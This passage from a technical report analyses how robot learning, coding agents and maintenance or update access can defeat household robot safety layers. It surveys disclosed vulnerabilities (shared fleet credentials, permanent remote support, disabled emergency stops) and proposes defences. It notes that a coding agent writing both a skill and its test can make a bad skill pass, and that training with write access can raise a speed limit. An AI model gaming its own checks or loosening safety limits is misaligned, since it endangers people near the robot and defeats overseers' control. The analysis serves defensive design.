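| Wang and colleagues | Eight, from restocking shelves to brewing tea | About 60 robot-hours | Average score of 0.95 out of 1 |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Five, including phone packaging | Attempts by up to 96 robots | 93.3–99.2% success in 120 trials per task |
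| *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* | Four | Up to 200 attempts | From about 30% to about 90% success |

These impressive results concern task performance. Amin and colleagues measured success rates and tasks completed per hour, and Wang and colleagues measured task scores and, for long tasks, completion times. If a robot bumped someone's hand while delivering a cup, the attempt could count as a success unless the person labelling it marked it down. The method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* could then add the bump to the training data for every robot.

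### Programs that a language model writes

A language model can also change a robot's behaviour by writing a new program for each request. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*, Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026) gave control of a real UR3e arm to a model running on a single workstation. The model started with written instructions for simple toy tasks and had to adapt them to other tasks, such as stacking cups of different sizes or putting a new shape through its matching hole. It completed 30 of 45 trials without anyone intervening.

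Talwar and colleagues also counted safety stops. In 15.8 hours of operation, the arm triggered seven protective stops by itself and the operator pressed the emergency stop once, an average of about one stop every two hours. The stops worked as intended, but a household robot that relied on them this often would need them to be very dependable.

Every program the model wrote had to send its commands through a separate service, which capped speed and grip force and kept the target position inside a box. The model couldn't modify this service, but the service checked the position of only one point, between the gripper's fingertips. In two trials, the model rotated the gripper by 90 degrees while that point stayed inside the box. The gripper's body swept towards the arm in one trial and into the table in the other.

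An agent can also rewrite the tools that later programs use. In *RegHarness* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent read the logs of failed attempts and revised a library of robot skills. The language model that controlled the simulated robot stayed the same, but its successes rose from 71 of 180 trials with the old library to 135 with the revised one. A stricter rule for deciding which completed steps to keep raised this to 158.

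Liu and colleagues required each revision to pass tests and arrive switched off. They then chose which ones to enable, accepting 41 of 55 in one round. This is close to the approval step in a signed release and is probably the system's best feature for safety. But an agent that writes both a skill and its test can make a bad skill pass. In this system, the agent also set the threshold for a check on whether the gripper was holding an object, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this check can give the wrong result.

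Other work suggests that makers will want such agents. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) compares direct control with URAI, a system in which agents use robot tools that agents can write and improve. In 100 paired attempts, URAI alone succeeded in 40 and direct control alone in 5. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), an overview of the field, includes a system in which one agent revises the tools that another agent uses on a real robot. It also describes coding agents that train control networks, so permission to write code may amount to permission to replace the control model.

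### What owners can install today

Owners of some robots can already download new skills. Unitree opened its UniStore to owners of its G1 humanoid in May 2026, with movements such as dancing and boxing, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem* (2026). A developer trains a movement model and uploads it, and an owner sends it from the cloud to the robot with one tap in a phone app, as Yicai Global's *China's Unitree Robotics Launches Public Beta Testing of World's First Humanoid Robot* describes. EHangzhou's *Humanoid robots get an app store, lowering barrier to play, creativity* (2025) mentions a similar platform from AgiBot.

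Even a signed movement may be unsafe in the owner's home. A boxing routine that is harmless in an open hall can hurt someone in a narrow kitchen.

The ability to learn new tasks at home is less proven. 1X (2026) announced in January that NEO can turn a spoken or written request into a new action. One model generates a video of what should happen, and another converts the video into movements. One of the tasks 1X describes is brushing a person's hair, which it says NEO did without any earlier example. It also says NEO can collect its own training data. The announcement gives no success rates, which matter for a task like brushing hair because the robot's hand moves close to the person's eyes.

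In July, 1X still planned to put the first NEO robots into American homes at the end of 2026, with human operators controlling them at first, according to Mielnik (2026) in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*. Citing Wired, 钟 (2026) reports in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* that engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some movements in a NEO demonstration. Demonstrations are therefore weak evidence of what NEO will teach itself in a customer's home.

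### How behaviour changes while the programs stay the same

The program that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds, and the robot's behaviour depends on the weights. For example, a controller with one weight, w, might set the robot's speed to w times the distance to its target. At 2 metres, a weight of 0.25 gives 0.5 metres per second and a weight of 0.4 gives 0.8. The program is identical in both cases, so a check that covers only executable files would find no difference.

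Checking the weights as well only partly solves that problem. *VLRLA* (2026) presents a method for improving a robot during use without changing any weights. The model receives a record of its earlier observations, actions and rewards as an extra input, which changes the actions it chooses. Talwar and colleagues saw a similar effect when their language model repeated tasks it had just completed. With its earlier measurements and scripts still available, it needed about half the time.

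A robot's performance also depends on its computing budget. *OpenRUA* (2026) reports that a coding agent's success rate on a set of robot tasks rose from 50 to 70 percent when its limit was raised from 100 turns to 200, with the same model and tools.

If the model runs on a remote server, the robot may have no weights to check. The maker can replace the model overnight without installing anything on the robot, and remote attestation will return the same result before and after. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists splitting the work between a server and the robot as one way to get smooth control from slow models. Feng and colleagues put update services, cloud training and shared fleet models in the same layer of a robot system. This grouping makes sense because any of them can change how a whole fleet moves.

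### Why old tests don't cover the new model

A test shows how one set of weights behaved. Retraining changes many weights together, and the effects aren't limited to the task the engineers had in mind. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports that training on some tasks also improved performance on others that weren't trained. Retraining could also make an untrained task more dangerous, so retesting only the trained task isn't enough. Performance doesn't always improve steadily either. In experiments by Amin and colleagues, the number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round of learning and rose only after the second.

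A higher success rate can hide a new danger. Suppose retraining raises the chance of hitting someone's hand from 1 in 10,000 handovers to 1 in 1,000. A maker that runs 120 trials has only an 11 percent chance of seeing even one such hit.

Counting hours of operation doesn't help much at this scale either. After 60 robot-hours without a dangerous movement, the maker could be 95 percent confident only that the rate of such movements was below 0.05 per hour, which is 50,000 times the upper limit for PL d.

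Measurements of the brakes, bumper and safety controller remain valid for a new model as long as those parts are unchanged and the model stays within the loads and speeds tested. The maker can also test each new version on the same set of dangerous situations, which catches known problems and costs less than waiting for them to occur.

### A faster way to hand over a cup

Suppose the example robot learns to hand over a cup under the scoring rule that Amin and colleagues used, with 50 steps per second. The robot starts 3 metres from the handover point. At first it drives at 0.3 metres per second, stops, then extends its arm by 0.6 metres at 0.4 metres per second. It accelerates at 1 m/s² and brakes at 2 m/s².

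In one design, learning can change only the requested motion. If the learned controller commands more than 0.5 metres per second and the wheels exceed that speed, the safety controller cuts the torque and the attempt fails. The robot therefore learns to drive just below the limit. It also learns to extend its arm while still driving, which can save 1.5 seconds.

In the other design, learning can also change the speed limit. The robot loses points when it stops, so raising the limit improves its score, and training keeps raising it until the wheels reach the motors' maximum of 1.5 metres per second.

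| What learning can alter | Driving speed | Time | Score | Top speed of the hand | Peak force in a collision with the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before learning) | 0.3 m/s | 11.7 s | −586 | 0.4 m/s | F |
| The requested motion | 0.5 m/s | 6.4 s | −319 | 0.9 m/s | 2.25 F |
| The requested motion and the speed limit | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 s | −156 | 1.9 m/s | 4.75 F |

The last column assumes constant effective mass and contact stiffness, so force is proportional to speed.

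The first design can still be dangerous even when its speed limit works. The hand can now hit someone with more than twice the force because the speeds of the base and the arm add up. The maker's earlier handover tests would have missed this because the robot was standing still. The robot also now normally drives at a speed it used to reach only after a fault. The maker needs a separate limit on the total speed of the hand, and should test handovers at the highest speeds the limits allow, not just at the speeds the current model usually uses.

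Still, those tests would give the maker a worst case that also holds for the next model, which they wouldn't do in the second design. The robot's stopping distance grows from 11 to 71 centimetres, and both channels of the safety controller still agree because both have the new limit.

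## How maintenance and update authority defeats safety layers

In the handover example, training removed the speed limit because it could write to the safety controller. A technician with a service cable or a stranger with the maker's password can often do the same. Update authority is the power to install or change software, models or safety settings on a robot. Anyone with update authority over two protections can switch both off, even if the protections share no hardware.

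Much of this authority comes with maintenance access, meaning any route intended for repair, diagnosis, calibration or remote support. These routes tend to be powerful because technicians need to change the robot to make most repairs.

### Routes to the safety controller

Suppose the maker of the example robot has given its support staff the usual tools.

| Route | Why the maker has it | What it can change | How many robots it affects |
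|---|---|---|---|
| Update server | To deliver features and security fixes | Every program and setting, including the speed limit | All 100,000 |
| Remote support | To diagnose a fault without a visit | The main computer, and through it the safety controller's settings | Any robot that is online |
| Debug port | To program the robot in the factory and repair it | The memory of the processor behind the port | One, unless the memory holds a secret that all robots share |
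| Service mode | To run the wheels on a stand or the arm with its covers off | It suspends the bumper stop and the watchdog | One, until someone turns the mode off |
| Safety-parameter file | To use one safety program in several models | The speed limit, wheel radius and watchdog timeout | One, or all if the update server distributes the file |

Someone has to open a robot to use its debug port, but an attacker can buy a robot and take as long as they need. If its memory contains a password that works on every other robot, the attacker can read it through the port and then access the whole fleet remotely.

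Service mode is more likely to cause harm by accident than through an attack. If a technician forgets to turn it off, the robot drives normally but no longer stops when its bumper touches someone. Changing the parameter file takes no programming skill, since it only requires editing a number.

### What a shared authority does to the odds

Suppose a robot has two protections on separate processors, each with its own password, and let p = 0.01 be the probability that somebody compromises a given one in a year. If the two events are independent, the probability of losing both is

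p² = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now add a support account that can rewrite both, and let q = 0.001 be the probability that somebody compromises it in a year. The account is ten times as hard to break into as either protection. The total becomes

q + (1 − q)p² = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

which is 11 times as high. The shared account has the same role here as common causes had in the hardware calculation, and it likewise dominates the result. All the figures are invented, but they show which improvements would help.

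| Design | Both protections lost separately | Both lost through the shared account | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared account | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Shared account | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| Shared account, each protection ten times harder to compromise | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.0010 |
| Shared account, with a third protection that it can also rewrite | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.0010 |
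| Shared account ten times harder to compromise | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

A third protection would be expensive and would lower the total by only 9 percent. The shared account adds less to the total than the separate routes do only if q is below p², so the account would have to be more than 100 times as hard to compromise as a single protection.

The two kinds of loss are also distributed differently. In a fleet of 100,000 robots, about ten a year lose both protections separately, each in a different home. The shared account adds an average of 100 robots a year, but that average comes from a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing the entire fleet. Over an eight-year product life, the chance is about 0.8 percent, so a maker could operate for a decade without an incident and learn very little about this risk.

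### Why attacks are not random events

The calculation treats p and q as fixed rates, which understates the risk from attackers. Fixed rates suit random faults, because one cracked solder joint doesn't make a crack in the other channel more likely. But someone who has defeated one protection has shown skill and intent, and may already be inside the robot. If half of such people go on to defeat the second protection, the probability of losing both is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is 50 times the independent figure even without a shared account.

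Attackers can also choose when to act. Two random faults are dangerous together only if the second occurs before anyone repairs the first. An attacker can raise the speed limit in March and wait until June to make the robot drive too fast. Until then the robot behaves normally, because the higher limit has no visible effect until a command exceeds the old one.

The probability q also depends on what the account can do. An account that controls 100,000 robots may attract attackers who would never bother with a single household, so giving an account control of more robots can raise both the chance of an attack and the damage it would cause.

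Finally, the effort needed to find a flaw can fall suddenly. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) report that an AI agent supervised by people found 38 vulnerabilities in three consumer robots in about seven hours, against an estimated 33 hours for human experts. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed the agent and sells robot security, and they say their timings were not controlled measurements. They also claim that such discoveries used to take months, which their own 33-hour estimate doesn't support. For one of the robots, a separate human team got similar results in about five hours. Even so, a speed-up of three to five times would matter to a maker that relies on attackers not knowing much about robots.

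### One robot's credentials, thousands of robots

Several disclosures in 2026 involved a maker's cloud service that accepted one robot's credentials for other robots. In February, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his own DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a game controller. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, describes how an AI coding assistant helped him and how he accidentally gained access to strangers' machines, which he did without breaking into DJI's servers. According to Keller, writing for the retailer Digitec, the authorisation for his own robot was enough to get data from many others, including from their cameras and microphones.

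DJI responded within a day, but its repair shows how hard it is to withdraw authority from a large system. Malwarebytes reports in *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* that a DJI spokesperson told The Verge the flaw was already fixed, and that about half an hour later Azdoufal demonstrated that thousands of robots were still reporting to him. DroneXL (2026) explains that the first patch hadn't reached all of DJI's service nodes. Keller says access has definitely been impossible since 11 February. Azdoufal said he had found at least two more flaws.

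Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), an article on a small news site, reports that a researcher known as tokay0 found a similar problem in Shark vacuum cleaners. Each vacuum had its own digital certificate, which is good practice, but someone could use one vacuum's certificate to command others in the same cloud region. He tested this only between two vacuums he had bought. He also saw about 674,000 serial numbers on the network give the kind of reply linked to the command feature, but this is not a count of machines he controlled. SharkNinja corrected the permissions on its servers in July, so owners didn't have to install anything.

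The Hookii Neomow, a robotic lawn mower, was one of three robots that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues assessed. A debug service on the mower gave anyone on the same home network full control of its main computer without a password. That computer contained credentials shared across the fleet, and the maker's message server still had its factory administrator password. The researchers counted 267 connected robots and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them.

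Mammotion, another maker of robotic mowers, had 14 flaws in its services, some of which allowed attackers to control a mower remotely. Olivier (2026), in *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance*, adds that about 337,000 accounts were exposed.

An attacker who can only send commands to a fleet has less power than one who can update it, because a safety controller can still enforce its own limits on commands. On the Neomow, the researchers fully controlled the main computer of their test mower, but for the rest of the fleet they demonstrated only sending commands and accessing data.

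### Remote support that owners couldn't remove

In May 2026 the security researcher Andreas Makris showed that Yarbo's yard robots, which mow grass or clear snow depending on the attachment, kept a permanent remote-support connection open. This was a maintenance feature working as Yarbo intended. AHA!, the group that assigned the flaw its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVE), reports in *CVE-2026-7413* (2026) that the connection gave full administrator access, that owners could not turn it off, and that it survived a factory reset.

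The connection required a password, so AHA! rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10. But according to a second record, published by GCVE (2026), every robot with that firmware had the same built-in credentials. A third, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7415* (2026), describes a messaging service on the robot that accepted control messages from any device on the same network without a login. Severity scores apply to each flaw separately, so a maker that fixes only flaws above a certain score could leave the most damaging combination in place.

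Official updates made the problem worse. According to TechSpot, an owner could change the password or delete the remote-access files, but the next firmware update would restore the original password and the files. Yarbo plausibly explained that it had designed the file recovery to repair critical files after accidental deletion or damage, but such a mechanism also restores files that the owner removed on purpose.

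In *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, Hollister (2026) describes a test in which Makris, in Germany, took over a 200-pound (91 kg) Yarbo in California with its owner's permission. Hollister, a journalist, lay on the ground while the robot reversed towards him with its blades switched off. It climbed onto him and pinned him until Makris moved it away. Hollister doesn't mention any injury. No protection on the robot prevented the contact, though this was a single trial under remote manual control.

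Makris also says that a remote command can release the robot's emergency stop after someone has pressed it. If he is right, the stop button depends on software that a remote user can reach, unlike the example robot's button, which has its own wiring to safe torque off. The claim remains unconfirmed. The test didn't cover it, and Yarbo (2026) accepted the core findings the day after Makris published them but didn't mention the stop button.

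Yarbo had at first told Makris that his robot was completely secure. After the publicity, it quickly shut the support connections and reset the shared passwords. Yarbo (2026) later announced that it had revoked the old remote-support credentials, and in a separate notice that firmware 3.13.11 replaces shared connection credentials with separate ones for each robot. Neither notice cites an independent test. Yarbo's co-founder also told The Verge (2026) that future support connections would be temporary and that users would have to start them. Yarbo keeps each robot's new administrator password, which protects the fleet but makes it harder for owners to check that promise.

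### Bluetooth and unsigned updates

Attackers can reach some robots over Bluetooth, without using the internet. The other two robots in the study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues were the Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton that helps its wearer walk, and the HOBOT S7 Pro, a window cleaner that holds itself to the glass by suction. Both accepted Bluetooth connections from any device in range. The exoskeleton's 177 listed commands include some that control its motors. The researchers ran 16 commands on the window cleaner, including some that operated its motors.

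Updates were no better protected. The exoskeleton checked new firmware with a short checksum, which detects transmission errors, but anyone can calculate a valid checksum for a forged file. The window cleaner's update service accepted deliberately harmless test data without checking a signature. The researchers therefore showed that the service would accept unapproved files, but not that a malicious release would run.

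IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), a post by one of the study's co-authors, states the physical danger more strongly than the paper does. The post says strangers could operate the exoskeleton's motors from up to 70 metres away, but the paper gives that distance for the window cleaner, based on its radio module's data sheet. The paper also describes a possible error that could reverse the exoskeleton's motor settings, but nobody confirmed it on a working device. The safest reading is that both products lacked a basic check on who was sending commands, and that nobody has measured what could happen to a wearer.

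Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report no fixes from any of the three makers. They chose not to request CVE numbers because they think the CVE system does little to get flaws repaired, so owners have no official record against which to check a later fix.

Unitree's robots have had both kinds of weakness. The public record for CVE-2025-2894 describes an undocumented remote-access service on the Go1 robot dog, which gave complete control to the manufacturer and anyone else with the right key. Later in 2025, Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a Bluetooth flaw that gave an attacker full control of the computer in robots including the newer Go2 robot dog and the G1 humanoid. *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, published by the IEEE Robotics and Automation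 Society, quotes Makris as saying that an attacker could also block new firmware and that robots could infect each other. Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only rebooted the robot. They had contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July.

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes a teardown and software study of a G1 in September 2025. The robot protected its configuration files with two layers of encryption but used fixed keys, so someone with a copy of the files could decrypt them. It also sent audio, images and motor data to outside servers without asking the owner. These findings mostly concern privacy, but makers also keep limits on a robot's behavior in configuration files. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reports that Benn Jordan used the Wi-Fi password to run commands of his choice on Unitree's robot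 dogs.

Another Bluetooth attack on the G1 followed in August 2026. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the researcher Olivier Laflamme gained full control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, cameras and speakers. One flaw was in a Unitree cloud service, which gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in user without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme thinks the attack could spread from robot to robot, but he tested it on only two robots in one room.

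This time Unitree worked with the researcher, Laflamme. It repaired the cloud service in July, before he published his findings. It released new firmware on 1 September and paid him $6,700 in rewards. He hasn't tested the firmware fix.

### When the safety controller is within reach

Transport robots from Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR), which work in factories and warehouses, are the clearest test of the argument. They have a separate safety controller made by SICK, and MiR has published advisories on two weaknesses that lead to opposite results.

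In the first case, MiR's robots came with default accounts for their web interface, so anyone on a robot's Wi-Fi network who knew the credentials could take control of it. But MiR's *PSA-006* says this didn't affect the emergency stop, because the independent safety controller provides it.

In the second, CVE-2020-10276, the safety controller had a default password of its own. MiR's *PSA-007* (2021) says an attacker on the robot's internal network could use it to change the controller and effectively disable the emergency stop. The separate processor and sensors would then no longer help. MiR adds that another flaw could give access to the internal network through the robot's Wi-Fi, so an attacker might not need a cable. *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software*, an advisory from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes CVE-2020-10276 in the same terms.

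The official US record, NVD's *CVE-2020-10276*, identifies the stop as the one that acts when an object gets too close to the robot. Navigation would still work, so the change would be hard to notice before an accident. MiR has shipped its robots with unique passwords since June 2020, but owners of older robots must change the password themselves. None of these documents reports an actual attack.

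Fortune's *Popular Robots Have Security Flaws That Could Make Them Dangerous* (2017) reports that IOActive researchers could remotely disable key safety features on industrial arms made by Universal Robots. IOActive says that four of the six makers it contacted in that period replied, that two promised fixes but never delivered them, and that one flaw was repaired more than a year later.

In the best-known real attack on a safety controller, in 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the Triconex safety controllers, which Schneider Electric makes to shut a plant down in an emergency. According to FireEye, the security company that investigated, the intruders took over the workstation that engineers used to program the controllers. They then installed software, now known as Triton, that could rewrite the controllers' programs. Schneider Electric later said that the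 controllers' physical key switches had been in the position that permits programming.

During the attack, the redundant processors in some controllers failed a comparison of their programs, and those controllers shut the plant down safely, which exposed the intruders. No injuries were reported. The redundancy worked only because the intruders had made a mistake. If they had written the same working program to every processor, the comparison would have found no difference.

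### Mistakes and insiders

The shared account's q includes the maker's own errors as well as outside attacks. Suppose the maker sends out ten releases a year, and one release in 10,000 contains an undetected error that disables both protections. Even without an attacker, q = 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001, the figure used above.

Such errors spread quickly. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to computers running its software. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed by then. The example robot's watchdog would detect a crash like that, but not a wrong wheel radius in a configuration file.

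Insiders can cause harm without exploiting a flaw. In 2000, Vitek Boden, a former employee of the company that installed the sewage control system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, used its equipment and software to send false commands to pumping stations. The system still accepted them, and about 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks and waterways.

A robot maker might have 20 support staff with access to every robot. If each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of misusing that access, they add about 0.002 to q, twice the figure assumed for all causes in the calculation. If they share one password, the maker may be unable to tell which of them made a change. Yarbo says its new system will record who connects to a robot, when and for what reason, which suggests its old one didn't record all of this.

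### How well the record supports the argument

The table sets out what access each robot disclosure required and how far it reached.

| Product and year | Access needed | Furthest part reached | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiR transport robots, 2020 | The robot's internal network | Safety controller | Unique passwords on new robots; owners must change older ones |
| Unitree Go2, G1 and others, 2025 | Bluetooth range | Main computer | Stopped replying to the researchers |
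| DJI Romo, 2026 | An owner's own authorisation | Other robots' cameras and microphones | Closed by 11 February, after an incomplete first fix |
| Hookii Neomow, 2026 | Home network for one robot, then the maker's server | Main computer of one robot, command channel of 267 | No fix reported |
| Hypershell X, 2026 | Bluetooth range | Motor commands | Declined to take reports |
| HOBOT S7 Pro, 2026 | Bluetooth range | Motor commands and update service | No fix reported |
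| Yarbo yard robots, 2026 | Internet and a shared password | Main computer; release of the emergency stop claimed but not shown | Separate credentials for each robot |
| Shark vacuum cleaners, 2026 | A certificate from one vacuum | Another vacuum's controls and camera | Fixed on the server in July |
| Unitree G1 EDU, 2026 | Bluetooth range | Main computer | Server fixed in July, firmware released in September |

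The DJI, Hookii, Yarbo and Shark disclosures are strong evidence that one credential can reach a whole fleet, and three of these makers have changed their systems as a result. There is also good evidence that maintenance access can defeat a properly separate safety controller, but it comes from industrial systems, in MiR's own advisory and the Triton attack. None of the consumer disclosures in the table shows that anyone rewrote a separate safety controller.

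The absence of such a demonstration is only weak evidence that safety controllers in home robots are well protected. The published findings on these products don't describe a separate safety controller, and some cheap robots may not have one. Researchers also have little reason to continue once they control the main computer, and testing whether an arm or a blade still stops is dangerous.

None of these accounts reports that a takeover injured anyone. IOActive shows what a deliberate attack might do by citing an accident at an Alabama factory, where a woman died when an industrial robot restarted. Mayoral-Vilches quotes the review by Surve and colleagues, who knew of no major public attack on a humanoid.

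In 2024, strangers hijacked Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities and used them to shout insults at their owners, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported. One of the machines chased a dog. According to Malwarebytes, only the phone app checked the PIN meant to protect the camera on Ecovacs robots. A vacuum cleaner can do little physical harm, so its safety record is weak evidence of what would happen if someone hijacked a robot with an arm.

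The published cases are also a poor sample for estimating how common such flaws are, because researchers choose promising targets and seldom write about robots they failed to break into. A 2025 test by South Korea's consumer watchdog is more informative because it compared six vacuum brands. According to Malwarebytes, the test found serious flaws in three Chinese models, while Samsung and LG did well. Six brands are too few to estimate a rate, but the result shows that an ordinary household product can be competently protected.

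The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, has a new database. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that it has 255 records specific to robots, and that an attacker could exploit 167 of them over a network without a login. Only 127 had confirmed evidence of a fix. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, though this is not a count of proven attacks.

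More disclosures of the same kind would add to these counts without settling the main uncertainty. Researchers would learn more by giving testers full control of the main computer and support account of a home robot that has a separate safety controller, then checking whether the wheels still stop at the limit.

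## Designs that keep update authority away from the safety layer

The example robot would fail that test because the support account can rewrite its speed limit. The maker has five ways to take this authority away from the account, but each leaves someone who could still loosen the limit.

| Design | Who loses authority over the limit | Who could still loosen it | Closest experience |
|---|---|---|---|
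| Limit fixed in hardware | Everyone who works through software, including the maker | Someone who replaces parts | Motor physics |
| Safety firmware with its own keys and approvers | Staff and services that release ordinary software | The safety approvers, or a thief with enough of their keys | Cars |
| Switch at the robot | Anyone far away | Someone at the robot with an approved file | Industrial safety controllers |
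| Settings that remote software can only tighten | Anyone who can only send settings | Whoever can replace the safety firmware | A similar rule in robot-learning research |
| Short-lived maintenance permissions | Support staff without a current job on that robot | Whoever issues the permissions | Makers' plans and recommendations |

### Limits fixed in hardware

A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply, and it stops gaining speed when the two voltages are equal. At 1.5 metres per second, the example robot's wheel motors turn at 300 radians per second and generate about 15 volts. If a fixed regulator supplied the drives with only 6 volts, the robot's top speed would be about 0.6 metres per second. The safety controller would still stop the robot at 0.5 metres per second, so the regulator would limit the speed only if someone had raised or disabled the controller's threshold.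 The robot's maximum kinetic energy would then be 5.4 joules instead of 34.

A larger gear ratio would also cap the speed, but it would increase the force. With a ratio of 50 instead of 20, each ampere adds 25 newtons of push instead of 10, so the maker would have to cut the current limit from 4 amperes to 1.6 to keep the total push at 80 newtons. A separate circuit can cap the force directly by triggering safe torque off whenever a wheel motor draws more than 5 amperes, so the robot can't keep pushing with more than 100 newtons.

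The weakness is that the maker loses update authority too. If accidents showed that 100 newtons was too much, and the lower limit in software was unreliable, someone would have to replace the circuit in every robot. Some drives can also push a motor past its normal top speed by weakening its magnetic field, so the maker should measure the top speed using software its engineers have written to drive the motor as fast as possible.

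### Separate keys and approvers

In this design, the safety controller accepts firmware only if it is signed with safety keys, which the ordinary release team doesn't hold. The main computer passes the file on but can't approve it.

Cars show why the last processor in the chain should check an update's signature itself. According to *Security in Automotive Networks* (2017), workshops could reprogram some vehicle controllers over the internal network using only a simple password, which car tuners often knew. The paper proposes a central security module that verifies the sender and the signature before an update reaches a controller. If the example robot's main computer played that role, an intruder who controlled it could approve any update.

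*Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on security chips in vehicles, describes a root key that authorises intermediate keys, which sign the firmware. The robot needs a separate root key for each team, not just separate intermediate keys, because whoever controls a shared root can authorise new intermediate keys for both teams.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for AI chips, suggests requiring different numbers of signatures for different kinds of update. It also notes that an update could change how the chip accepts later updates. On a robot, an update of that kind should need the most signatures, because it can remove all the other requirements.

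As an invented example, suppose the release team and the safety team each have a 0.001 chance of being compromised in a given year. If these events were independent, the chance of both would be one in a million. But the teams have the same employer and perhaps the same build server. If one compromise in 20 reaches both teams, the chance is about 0.00005, which is 20 times better than the shared support account rather than 1,000 times better. This suggests that a separate build server adds more protection than an extra signature from a colleague in the same office.

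### A switch at the robot

The safety controller's memory can have a hardware input that blocks writing. If the maker wires this input to a button under a screwed-down cover, nobody can install safety firmware unless someone is holding down the button. An attack on the safety firmware of 100,000 robots would then need a person at each one.

The button must not be wired through the main computer, because an intruder on that computer could then falsely report that someone had pressed it. The switch must also return to its safe position by itself, so that nobody can leave it in the programming position, as happened in the Triton attack.

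The owner can't inspect firmware, so the button has to supplement the signatures. An intruder could display a convincing message asking the owner to press it. The safety controller would still reject an unsigned file, but it would accept a file signed by a thief who had enough safety keys.

*ASSURED* (2018) proposes a similar design for connected devices in general. The manufacturer sets conditions for each update, and a local authority can add its own conditions and verify the installation. In a home, that authority could be the owner. The design has no physical switch, though, and user tests would be needed to find out how well robot owners judge update requests.

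### Settings that remote software can only tighten

The maker may want to lower the speed limit without visiting anyone. The safety controller can allow this by always using the lowest of three numbers:

speed limit = min(hardware ceiling, limit in the safety firmware, limit requested remotely)

If the ceiling is 0.6 metres per second, the firmware limit is 0.5 and the request is for 0.2, the robot's top speed is 0.2. A request for 1.5 would leave the top speed at 0.5. The runtime monitor could use the same input to slow the robot near people, and an attacker who hijacked the monitor could only remove that extra slowing.

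Each setting needs its own definition of "tighter". It means a shorter timeout for the watchdog and a larger number for the wheel radius, because a larger radius makes the safety controller calculate a higher speed and stop the robot sooner. This rule would have rejected the faulty 0.09-metre measurement caused by the slipping wheels. When a wheel wears down, its true radius becomes smaller than the stored one, so the controller overestimates the robot's speed, which is the safer error.

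Less force isn't always safer. A weaker arm can drop a pot of hot soup, and a humanoid with too little torque in its knees falls over. The maker has to define a permitted range for such settings, with tests at both ends.

An attacker could also set every speed limit to zero and demand money to restore them. The example robot can stop safely, but stopping could endanger someone who relies on it to bring medicine. A person at the robot should therefore be able to restore the standard settings by pressing the button, without waiting for the maker.

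*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, describes a related restriction in a system called RegenHarness. Software that revises the robot's instructions and recovery routines can't weaken the rule for accepting its own revisions. The system has run on a real four-legged robot, in a trial that documented its operation but didn't measure what the revisions achieved.

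### Maintenance permissions that expire

The maker can issue a signed permission for each job instead of keeping a permanent support account. A permission might allow one technician to read the logs of one robot's arm drive and recalibrate its shoulder within the next 30 minutes, after the owner has agreed on the robot's screen. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) lists controlled maintenance access among the protections railways need, along with protected updates and network segmentation.

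If the maker handles 50 half-hour support sessions a day, support staff can access an average of one robot at any moment, compared with all 100,000 under the permanent account. Someone who steals a permission can access only one component of one robot for the rest of the half hour.

Someone who takes over the issuing service can issue unlimited permissions. The robot should therefore refuse any permission that covers the safety firmware, and the maker can cap the number issued per day. When a permission expires, the access ends, but a bad calibration stays in the arm until somebody corrects it. Service mode also needs its own timer so that the bumper stop turns back on when the technician leaves. Yarbo's promised support sessions are close to this design, but no independent test of them has been published yet.

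### Who may change what on the example robot

Suppose the maker adopts all five designs. It adds the 6-volt regulator and the 5-ampere circuit, moves the 80-newton force limit from the drives to the safety controller, and gives that controller its own current sensors. Nobody holds keys from both the release set and the safety set.

| Part | Who may change it | What the robot requires | Remotely? |
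|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | Model developers, through the release team | Two of three release keys | Yes |
| Motion software, including the drive firmware | Control engineers, through the release team | Two of three release keys | Yes |
| Force limit, downwards | The owner, support staff or the main computer | A value inside the tested range | Yes |
| Force limit, upwards to the tested maximum | Safety engineers | Two of three safety keys and the button | No |
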